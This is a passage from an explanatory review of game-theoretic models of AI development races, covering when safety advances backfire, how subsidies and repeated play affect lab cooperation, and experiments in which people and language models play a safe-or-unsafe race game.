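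In this example, a lab that finds a cheaper safety method also loses nothing by sharing it. If only one lab can halve its costs, it takes full precautions and still wins half the time. Its payoff is 0.5, its rival's is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. If it shares the method, its own payoff stays at 0.5, its rival's rises to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

But the result depends on the kind of advance. Research might make every AI somewhat safer before its developer takes any precautions, rather than reduce the performance lost to each precaution. The table compares that reduction with two advances that make every AI safer. One adds 0.2 to every lab's safety level without reducing performance. The other prevents a fifth of all disasters, however careful the lab, as an emergency shutdown system might. The calculations are original and use the settings of the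 worked example, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster at the start.

| Advance | Risk if labs gave up as much speed as before | Risk in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of safety costs a fifth less | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Every AI gains 0.2 of safety for free | 30% | 50% |
| A shutdown system prevents a fifth of disasters | 40% | 60% |

If the labs get 0.2 of safety without giving up any speed, they cut their other precautions by 0.2. Their total safety stays the same, and the whole gain goes into speed. Adding a little more safety still slows them as much as before, so they stop at the same level.

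The shutdown system raises the risk of disaster. It stops a fifth of disasters whatever precautions labs take, so each precaution now prevents only four-fifths as many as before. Precautions still slow a lab down just as much, so labs take fewer of them, and the equilibrium safety level falls to 0.4. A more effective system raises the risk further, until it prevents a third of disasters and the labs take no precautions at all. Improvements beyond that point reduce the risk.

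### Safer technology, riskier races

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find the same pattern between states. In their model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. States have a reason to wait because the danger disappears at the highest level of knowledge.

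In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 per cent each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys it until it is safe. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, they deploy it only if the laggard catches up. Below 17 per cent, both deploy it from the start. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting. Further improvements do help, since both states are already using the dangerous version.

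The states choose among a few versions, so a small advance can change their behaviour suddenly. Safety work can also backfire when labs can choose any level of precaution, as in the shutdown example, but the risk then rises gradually.

According to Stafford and colleagues, safety advances are more likely to backfire when enmity is low, because rivals are then more cautious to begin with and can cut back further. In the worked example, improvements to the shutdown system begin to reduce the risk once it prevents a third of disasters if enmity is 1, but it has to prevent half if enmity is 0.5. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back partial advances until they can make a powerful technology much safer, or work on the safety of a weaker version that states could use instead.

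In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancels only part of the safety gain. A 25 per cent increase in the productivity of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept their research share unchanged. But with less danger left, delay removes less of it, so labs speed up until the chance is 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

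So a safety advance is most likely to help if it reduces what a lab gives up by taking an extra precaution, rather than making carelessness less dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for the first kind of advance by improving the performance of safe designs, so that labs give up less by choosing them. Some safe designs may require no sacrifice. For example, reasoning step by step in words improves models' performance and also makes them easier to oversee.

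### When computing power costs less

Cheaper computing power makes both safety research and capability research cheaper, and Jensen and colleagues ask which grows more. In their model, labs buy computing power and divide it between the two. A lab's performance, p, and its odds of avoiding a disaster, s, are

p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ).

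The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as AI gets more powerful. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance.

Suppose a lab doubles both kinds of spending. Its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5. For identical labs, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power makes the race safer only when

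θ < α/β.

They tested this and their other results on a computer for many combinations of values, but did not prove them mathematically. They also cite evidence that harmlessness improves with a model's size about as fast as helpfulness does, which suggests α and β may be similar. The answer would then depend on whether θ is above or below 1, and nobody knows how much harder it is to make a much more capable AI safe.

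### Helping one lab

A government could instead give cheap computing power to one lab. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy makes the race almost perfectly safe, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favoured lab can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can make the race less safe, because the favoured lab still has to compete and its rivals cut corners on safety to keep up. The result for large subsidies assumes that a lab values only winning, and gains nothing from a more powerful AI once its rivals can't compete.

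Helping the more careful lab reliably reduces risk only when the labs' views are very far apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. If one lab believes that safety is trivially easy, it is better to help its competitor. When their views are closer, subsidizing the more careful lab often raises the risk. The same can happen when one lab thinks a disaster would be worse than the other lab does. That lab will not sacrifice much safety to keep up, so it may be safer to give the less careful lab a lead and let it slow down.

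Stafford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about laggards. When enmity is high and a laggard's technology works reasonably well, the laggard deploys it at once, because it expects to lose if it waits. If it catches up, its chances improve and it can be more careful. If it falls so far behind that it has almost no chance of winning, it gives up. Outsiders could therefore make the race safer by helping either side, but too little help for the leader, or for a laggard about to give up, could make the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model, may be better.

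## Can partial cooperation last without an enforced agreement?

A joint pledge to slow down fails in Gan's model because the labs choose only once. Real labs train one model after another and learn something about what their rivals are doing. A lab may then keep a pledge that nobody enforces, because if it cut safety, the others would stop holding back in later rounds. States may have to rely on such unenforced pledges. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observed that states have no central authority over them, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises.

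### When the same labs race again

The simplest strategy for sustaining cooperation in a repeated game is the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until someone cheats and then never cooperates again. Whether this threat deters cheating depends on the discount factor, d, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next round. For example, if a lab values next year's payoffs at 90 per cent of this year's and thinks the race has an even chance of continuing for another year, d is 0.45.

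Suppose the two labs in the worked example race repeatedly, with a new prize each time, and can choose only full safety or 0.8. If both choose full safety, each expects 0.50 a round. A lab that drops to 0.8 expects 0.55 in that round, but both labs then stay at 0.8 and expect 0.40 in every later round. Cheating therefore gains the lab about 0.05 once and costs it 0.10 in each round afterwards. A loss in every later round is worth d/(1 − d) times its size today, so cheating doesn't pay if

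d ≥ gain/(gain + loss).

Here d must be at least 0.34. Below that, the labs can't sustain any cooperation, because the model has no safety level between 0.8 and 1 for them to agree on.

If the labs can choose any safety level, they return to the one-shot equilibrium of 0.5 after a breach, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25 per round. The table shows the conditions needed to sustain four agreements.

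| Agreed safety level | Gain from the best cheat | Loss in each later round | Lowest d that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.00002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Full safety needs a d of only 0.17 when labs can choose any safety level, instead of 0.34. The temptation to cheat is practically the same in both versions, because even a lab that can choose any level does best against a fully safe rival by dropping to about 0.80. The threshold is lower because the punishment is harsher. After a breach, labs that can choose any level end up at 0.5, which is much worse for them than 0.8.

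Labs that care too little about the future to sustain full safety can still sustain a lower level, which is partial cooperation in the strict sense. When d is 0.1, they can sustain a safety level of about 0.74, which reduces the chance of disaster from 50 to 26 per cent.

### Why small improvements are easy to sustain

At the one-shot equilibrium, each lab's safety level maximizes its own payoff, so a small change in that level barely affects the payoff. But its rival's safety level is lower than the lab would like, so a small increase there clearly benefits it. If both labs raise their levels from 0.5 to 0.51, a lab that then lowers its level again gains about 0.000025 in that round and loses 0.005, 200 times as much, in every later round.

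The gain from cheating is second-order in the agreement's distance from the one-shot equilibrium, while the loss from punishment is first-order. An agreement on 0.6 is ten times as far from the equilibrium as one on 0.51, so the loss from a breach is ten times as large, but the gain from cheating is about a hundred times as large. Agreements further from the equilibrium therefore require more patience, but some improvement on it is possible at any d above zero.

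This holds beyond the worked example. The lecture notes *Infinitely Repeated Games* give a general result for two players whose payoffs change smoothly with their choices. If each player's payoff at the one-shot equilibrium depends on what the other does, the threat of returning to that equilibrium can sustain choices that leave both better off. A game with only two choices isn't smooth, so it can have a threshold below which cooperation is impossible.

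The threat of returning to the one-shot equilibrium goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Friedman proved that, if players are patient enough, this threat can sustain any outcome they all prefer to the one-shot equilibrium. In 1986, Fudenberg and Maskin proved that harsher punishments can sustain still more outcomes. In the worked example, a lab could hold its rival to a payoff of 0.07, instead of 0.25, by abandoning all its own precautions.

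Harsh punishments are much less attractive in an AI race than in the markets economists usually study. Customers benefit when a cartel breaks down, because the firms cut their prices, but labs punish a breach by taking fewer precautions, so the threat is useful only if nobody has to carry it out. If the labs had agreed on full safety, even a return to a safety level of 0.5 would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent, and a lab that abandoned all precautions would be certain to cause a disaster if it won.

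Repeating the game also doesn't guarantee any cooperation. Two labs that choose 0.5 in every round, whatever has happened before, are in equilibrium at every value of d. One of them could try to reach a better equilibrium by raising its safety level slightly and going further only if its rival matches it. Biologists call this strategy "raise-the-stakes", and it has no counterpart in a game where players can only cooperate fully or defect. If one lab goes up to 0.6 and its rival stays at 0.5, the first lab's payoff for that round falls from 0.25 to 0.24. If it goes straight to full safety, its payoff falls to 0.12. The smaller increase loses the lab about a fourteenth as much and is still large enough for a rival to respond to. As the biological models showed, though, a population of such strategies can erode over time.

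### What trade and arms races suggest

Countries that want low tariffs face a similar problem. Each would gain by raising its own tariff if the others did not respond. *A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1988) models two countries that keep tariffs low by threatening to return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium. Trade volume varies from period to period, and when it is high, a country has more to gain from a sudden tariff because the tariff applies to more goods.

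If the volume of trade rises so far that free trade would tempt countries to cheat, they can keep cooperating by both raising their tariffs enough to remove the temptation, then lowering them again when trade falls. Suppose 0.5 is the highest volume at which they can sustain free trade, and the volume rises to 0.8. By Bagwell and Staiger's formulas, with the slope of demand set at 1, each country would charge a tariff of 0.40 in the one-shot equilibrium, but a joint tariff of 0.15 is enough to sustain cooperation.

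AI labs could respond in the same way to an unusually valuable prize. Suppose d is 0.2, so that the two labs in the worked example can sustain full safety in an ordinary round. In a rare round, winning is worth three times as much as usual. The gain from cheating triples while the value of future cooperation stays the same, so the labs can no longer sustain full safety. But they can still hold their safety at about 0.80 for that round and return to full safety afterwards. This flexible agreement survives a round in which a fixed rule that allowed only full safety would break down, although its safety level is lowest when the stakes are highest.

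*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) examines how states can slow an arms race through unilateral action, tacit bargaining or negotiation. It draws on races from the 19th and 20th centuries that did not end in war. It also describes how uncertainty makes cooperation harder, because states misrepresent their intentions, have imperfect intelligence, and have trouble interpreting a rival's actions and controlling their own side.

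They also argue that a state that can detect and respond to its rival's move within a week is playing "a-game-a-week", so the length of a round depends on response time. Faster responses therefore raise d, just as greater patience does. Suppose a lab values a payoff a year from now at half its value today. Then d is 0.94 if its rival can respond to a breach within a month, 0.5 if the response takes a year, and 0.125 if it takes three years. In the worked example, a three-year delay would still allow an agreement on a safety level of 0.8, but not on full safety.

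### Is an AI race really a repeated game?

Many people expect a single decisive winner. If the first lab to build superintelligence wins for good, nobody can punish it afterwards. A known last round also undermines cooperation in all the earlier ones. In the last round, each lab in the worked example chooses 0.5 whatever has happened before. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the round before that, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. (If safety depends on the least careful lab, this argument can fail, because the last round has many equilibria and the labs can reward good conduct by choosing a better one.)

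Uncertainty about the end stops this unravelling. If the labs think that each new model has a 20 per cent chance of being the decisive one, d can be as high as 0.8, far above the level needed for full safety. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as they grow confident that the next model will decide the race. If labs can only cooperate or defect, cooperation ends suddenly when d drops below 0.34, but if they can choose any safety level, they can lower it gradually, to 0.8 when d is about 0.12 and to 0.6 when d is about 0.05. These figures assume that d stays constant afterwards. If it keeps falling, labs expect less cooperation in later rounds, so they have less to lose and lower their safety sooner.

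A disaster could also end the race, along with any chance of punishing the lab that caused it. In the calculations so far, the labs lose only that round's prize in a disaster and race again in the next round. If a disaster ends all later rounds too, they have more reason to be careful from the start. Two equal labs that make no threats then choose a safety level of about 0.61 instead of 0.5 when d, the value of the next round if no disaster prevents it, is 0.5. An agreement on full safety then needs a d of about 0.15 instead of 0.17. The possibility of a final disaster therefore helps cooperation slightly in this example, but it would help less if the labs expected to gain little from later rounds.

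The hardest problem is that small cuts in safety are difficult to see. Suppose two labs agree on a safety level of 0.8 but can't observe each other's safety directly, so they rely on signs such as incidents and test results. If a lab cheats, its rival has a 50 per cent chance of seeing a warning sign. If nobody cheats, the chance is 10 per cent. The lowest d that sustains the agreement then rises from 0.12 to 0.26, and the agreement breaks down after ten rounds on average even if both labs keep to it. This assumes that a small cut is as easy to detect as a large one. In practice small cuts would be harder to detect, so labs would have a reason to cheat by a little.

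Checking more often can also undermine cooperation. Rahman, in *The Power of Communication*, describes a result by Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz about firms that see only a noisy market price. When the price is low, the firms can't tell who has produced too much, so they have to punish everybody. As they respond more frequently, each observation contains less information. Cutting the time between responses to a hundredth also cuts the benefit of colluding for one period to a hundredth, but it cuts the loss from mistaken punishments only to about a tenth. Eventually the loss exceeds the benefit and collusion breaks down. Rahman shows that firms can sometimes restore it by communicating. For AI labs, this suggests that quick responses help only if someone can establish which lab has cut its safety.

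### A single race at any speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* deals with the first two problems by replacing the rounds with one continuous race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability, A, rises at that speed.

Meanwhile a safety threshold, X, rises at a constant rate g, somewhere between 0 and 1. It stands for how capable AI can be before the available safety research and institutions no longer make it safe. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold:

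D = max(A₁, A₂) − X.

If D is zero or less, there is no risk. Above zero there is a hazard, which may jump when the leader crosses the threshold and may rise as the leader moves further past it. If firms pause above the threshold, the existing AI remains dangerous until safety catches up. Firms can avoid all risk by staying at the threshold and developing at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

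Until a disaster, firm i earns profits at a rate of

exp(αA_i − βA_j).

The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is greater than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reason to hold back is fear of a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race, meaning the two capabilities and the safety threshold. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as harmful as the actual hazard does.

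- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has firms at the threshold pacing together forever.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the case where both firms race with the case where both pace. Their profits grow at a rate of α − β if both race, and at g times that rate if both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and it cannot be worth accepting a hazard greater than that.

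Above the upper cutoff, a leader will slow down even if the firm behind it keeps racing. Slowing down alone means giving up (1 − g)α of growth, so the leader does it only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that. It gives up more growth than at the lower cutoff because its rival's progress still hurts it. The range between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists because firms take profits from each other.

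### Racing, pacing or either

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The discount rate is 3, and the leader is exactly at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to the pace of safety research, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table shows the leader's expected payoff as a multiple of its initial rate of profit. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the row for a hazard of 0.9, and the other rows use the same formulas.

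| Effective hazard | Leader races | Leader slows, rival paces after catching up | Leader slows, rival keeps racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.389 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, the leader does best to race whatever its rival does later. Threats can't change this, because a firm that races from the threshold can never fall behind, so its rival can't increase the danger it faces or push its payoff below what it would get if both raced. Two firms that start level get 0.435 each by racing and 0.400 each by pacing forever, so either would break an agreement to pace. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms also discount the future heavily enough, both race forever in every equilibrium from a level start, even when they can respond to the whole history of the race.

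At 0.9, the leader does better by slowing down if it expects its rival to pace too after catching up, but not if it expects the rival to race past it. Both firms would prefer the pacing equilibrium, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. This resembles a stag hunt, even though the firms can choose from a full range of speeds. At 1.2, the leader does better by slowing down in either case, because even a short time without danger is worth more to it than its lead.

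A hazard of 0.3 is low only compared with the profits at stake. In this example, it means a 26 per cent chance of disaster in the time two racing firms' profits take to grow 2.7-fold. Pacing becomes possible only when that chance is at least 39 per cent. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. The example's values for α and β are illustrative, however. If β were 1.8 instead of 1, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, because firms that advance together would gain much less.

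Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, since firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would be 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.3 would be in the middle range. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to D, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racing firms then get ahead of safety so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

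Whether firms cooperate also depends on where they start. Firms already above the safety threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and they face the hazard while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms prefer waiting to racing only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. If they start at the threshold and race, they pass that point by the time their profits have grown by about 13 per cent. After that, both do better to keep racing, although they would have preferred to pace from the start.

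### How the threat works without rounds

Firms that respond only to the current state don't need to remember who broke a promise. If one firm gets ahead, the other races to catch up, which is already the right response. The firms could instead use a grim trigger, pacing until either one races and then racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, such strategies can sustain permanent pacing only if both firms prefer it to permanent racing. With the profit formula above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so memory doesn't make permanent pacing possible at lower levels of risk. Memory can, however, allow very patient firms to do better than permanent pacing by taking turns at risky development.

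This answers the objection that a single race leaves no opportunity to respond, but partly by assuming that the leader earns more than its rival without ever winning so decisively that the rival can no longer compete. If briefly speeding up could produce an AI that settled the race for good, the rival's response would come too late.

Although firms can choose any speed, the racing and pacing strategies use only three: 0 above the threshold, g at the threshold, and 1 when racing. As in the games with linear payoffs, a firm usually does best at one end of the range. The exception is pacing at g, where going faster would bring danger and going slower would waste safe progress. So two firms tied at the threshold either pace or race, and these strategies don't include an agreement to go only slightly faster than is safe. In the worked example, the labs can settle at any level in between.

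The model also takes safety progress as given, with the threshold rising at the rate g however much the firms spend on research. It can therefore show when firms will wait for safety, but not how much safety work they will pay for. If a firm could pay to raise the threshold, its rival would benefit too, so each might leave the expense to the other.

### When firms can't see each other's internal models

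A firm may develop an AI long before outsiders know what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model by letting each firm see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it, after a lag L. Before deployment, models earn no profits and create no danger. A firm that has agreed to pace can secretly race throughout the lag and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead.

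Pacing is impossible at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, for two firms that start level and face a constant hazard. Because the units of time are arbitrary, the last column shows how much two racing firms' profits would grow during the lag.

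| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | Growth in racing firms' profits over that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |

When the danger is only just high enough for pacing to be possible, even a short period of secrecy can ruin it. When the danger is near the upper cutoff, a firm has less to gain from a secret lead, because it will soon face the danger of using that lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an evaluator such as METR, which measures AI capabilities and risks, work inside the company. Firms would then have a self-interested reason to give outside evaluators the access that Amodei proposed. A firm that allows inspection removes one of its rival's reasons for racing, although the rival has to be open too.

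### When faster news makes stopping harder

More transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can only race or stop for good. In the model, the danger comes from developing more powerful AI, not from using existing AI, so it ends as soon as both firms have stopped. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random delay.

If the news is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first may wait too long for its rival to join it. In the paper's example, racing firms face a disaster after one unit of time on average. If each firm knows that the other is rational, endless racing is an equilibrium only when news takes more than 15 units to arrive. Even very poor monitoring rules out endless racing, because firms that both stop keep their profits without further danger and get a payoff of 10, compared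 with about 1.2 from racing forever.

This changes if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. Two rational firms might still stop together at an agreed time, or one might stop first and the other follow when it hears the news. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, but it also makes it more tempting to break an agreement to stop together, because a firm can keep racing for just the short time it takes to confirm that its rival has stopped.

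With these numbers, the firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, and one firm can stop first if news takes less than about 0.56. Between those two delays, neither way of stopping works, and rational firms race until a disaster occurs. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore end an agreement that worked when news was slower. If the chance that the rival is rational is below about 5 per cent, neither way works at any speed of news. Above about 12 per cent, at least one way works at every speed, although firms that could stop together may still race if each expects the other to race.

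## Do people, AI models and real labs behave as the models predict?

The models assume that each lab works out its best response and expects its rivals to do the same. Experiments can test whether people choose this way when their money depends on it. Two recent experiments use an AI race, but they offer only two choices, Safe and Unsafe. The best evidence on intermediate choices comes from experiments on other kinds of cooperation.

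### People in a two-choice race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han had pairs of people play rival companies in an online race based on the model by Han and colleagues. In each round, a Safe company moved forward one step and an Unsafe company one and a half. A Safe player earned 1 unit against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe player earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

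Winners, but not losers, then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The table shows what each player expects in a race of average length if both always make the same choice. It also compares the participants' choices with the predictions of an evolutionary model that Domingos and Han built for this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* recalculates those predictions, and the table uses the recalculated values.

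| Maximum setback risk | Payoff if both are always Safe | Payoff if both are always Unsafe | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

The evolutionary model predicts a sudden switch to safety between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. The 338 people in the analysis showed no such switch. Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but the data did not support it. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

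The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing these results. Participants chose Unsafe somewhat more often in this version, as the model predicts, but other differences between the versions may have affected the result. The three versions ran at different times, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent version but only 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. Once the analysis allows for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the versions are no longer statistically significant.

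Domingos and Han's model fits the data better when it assumes that success has very little influence on which strategies people copy. In the best-fitting version, β, which measures that influence, is 0.01, so a player earning 50 would copy one earning 60 only about 52 per cent of the time. A model this noisy predicts middling rates of Unsafe play under almost any payoffs, so the good fit is weak support for the theory.

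Each round allows only two choices, but players can vary how unsafe they are over a whole race, because the setback risk depends on the share of Unsafe rounds. When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 per cent, a player in a nine-round race whose rival always plays Safe does best by playing Unsafe exactly once. Even at 90 per cent, this raises the expected payoff from 59 to 99, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize and the setback risk is only 10 per cent. Equal labs in the race without luck are likewise tempted to be slightly less careful than their rivals. But participants in the experiment saw every Unsafe round and could respond to it, and they couldn't make a round only slightly unsafe. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would settle at an intermediate level of safety, or how they would respond to a small cut in safety.

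### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their planned tests failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to do what their rival had just done. The odds that a participant would be Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been Unsafe in the previous round. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. When the analysis gives each pair its own general tendency, the association is less than half as strong and falls just short of statistical significance.

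The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. The effect is hard to isolate, partly because playing Unsafe puts people ahead, so the leaders include many who were reckless to begin with.

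Other research suggests that laggards take risks. Domingos and Han cite contest experiments in which people gambled more when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took a larger share of the prize. Cabral's theory of research races predicts the same of firms. But this can't settle whether safety is better modelled as a binary or continuous choice, because the laggard can be less careful than the leader in both kinds of model.

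The experiment also differs from most of the continuous models, in which a lab suffers when a careless rival wins. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, so participants had no reason to care how careful their rival was, except that an Unsafe rival was faster.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in this game, with copies of each model playing against each other. It compared the first five rounds of 60 players from each model with those of 340 people. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 for the three Gemini models.

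Players run by the same AI model also tended to behave alike. An algorithm that groups similar sequences of play found eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. Every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two patterns, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano players followed one of three. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, since about half of its players fitted none of the patterns. Their average was close to the human average, but they did not respond to a rival's last move as people did.

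Claude Opus 5 behaved much more like a player in a binary model than people did. It was Unsafe in nearly every round when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high. It was Unsafe in a third of rounds overall, which suggests that it was already Safe at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, where the evolutionary model still predicts racing. This policy is the best one for two players who always make the same choice. They earn slightly more if both are Unsafe at 10 per cent, and much more if both are Safe at 60 and 90 per cent. Copies of one model usually make the same choice, but two strangers can't assume they will. The difference between Opus and people may therefore come partly from the opponents each faced.

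It is unclear whether the models understood the game. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The seven models in the comparison did not include this one and may have done better.

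The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. In the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. So a rate of 17 or 83 per cent describes a model under a particular prompt, and the same model could produce a very different race under another. In people, measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

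Races with more players did not clearly support the prediction that extra rivals make developers less careful. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano played it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. These are small pilot studies, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

### Does a wider choice help people cooperate?

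In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had 142 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two to nine. In half of the sessions, people could only cooperate or defect, and in the other half they could also choose any level in between. A game lasted a minute on average, and players could change their choice at any moment. In one version, two cooperators earned points at a rate of 14 each and two defectors 10 each, while a lone defector earned 18 and the cooperator 6.

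Pairs choosing between two buttons cooperated 57 per cent of the time. Cooperation was significantly lower with the slider, by roughly 20 percentage points in pairs according to the regression. The gap was smaller in large groups, where few people cooperated with either the buttons or the slider. Pairs with buttons also learned to cooperate, and their cooperation rate was 29 percentage points higher in the last seven games than in the first seven. With the slider, cooperation tended to decline as people played more games.

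Standard theory does not predict this difference. Payoffs on the slider vary linearly between those of the two-choice game, so full defection is still each player's best choice in a single round. With the payoffs above, players also need the same patience to sustain partial cooperation as full cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann found that too few people were willing to go first, although the slider could have helped cautious players by letting them start with a little cooperation and increase it if the others followed.

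In the slider game, a player who moves a fifth of the way to full cooperation while the other defects loses a fifth as much as one who cooperates fully. In the worked example, a lab that takes a similar first step loses far less than a fifth of what it would lose by cooperating fully, because its own precautions also protect it. Gradual cooperation therefore has a better chance among such labs than it had in this experiment, though nobody has tested whether people would use that opportunity.

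Gangadharan and Nikiforakis (2009), in *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?*, also found that players cooperated more when they had fewer choices. Their players contributed to a common pot and had either two or ten contribution levels to choose from. Having only two levels increased cooperation in groups of four, but according to Martínez-Martínez and Normann the effect was modest, appeared only in the early rounds, and was absent in pairs.

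Partial cooperation helped in *Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation* (Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona, 2022), an experiment with 384 students. In each round, half of the players could give up to 6 points to another player, who received 15 if they gave all 6. The players then switched roles. Everyone played some games with one fixed partner and others among strangers in groups of 12, where they could see only the average amount given. One version allowed players to give only 0 or 6 points, while three others allowed half-point steps from 0 to 6.

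The effect among strangers depended on what a partial effort achieved.

| Choices and returns | Points needed for about half the benefit | Cooperation among strangers | Cooperation in fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | – | 44% | 81% |
| Any level, constant returns | 3 | 58% | 83% |
| Any level, most of the benefit comes early | 1.5 | 62% | 83% |
| Any level, most of the benefit comes late | 4.5 | 43% | 70% |

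The increase to 62 per cent is statistically significant and the increase to 58 per cent is nearly so, but none of the changes in fixed pairs is significant. Camera and colleagues attribute the gains to a fall in the number of people who never gave anything. Some people who would otherwise have given nothing contributed when they could give a modest amount, but only if a modest contribution produced some benefit.

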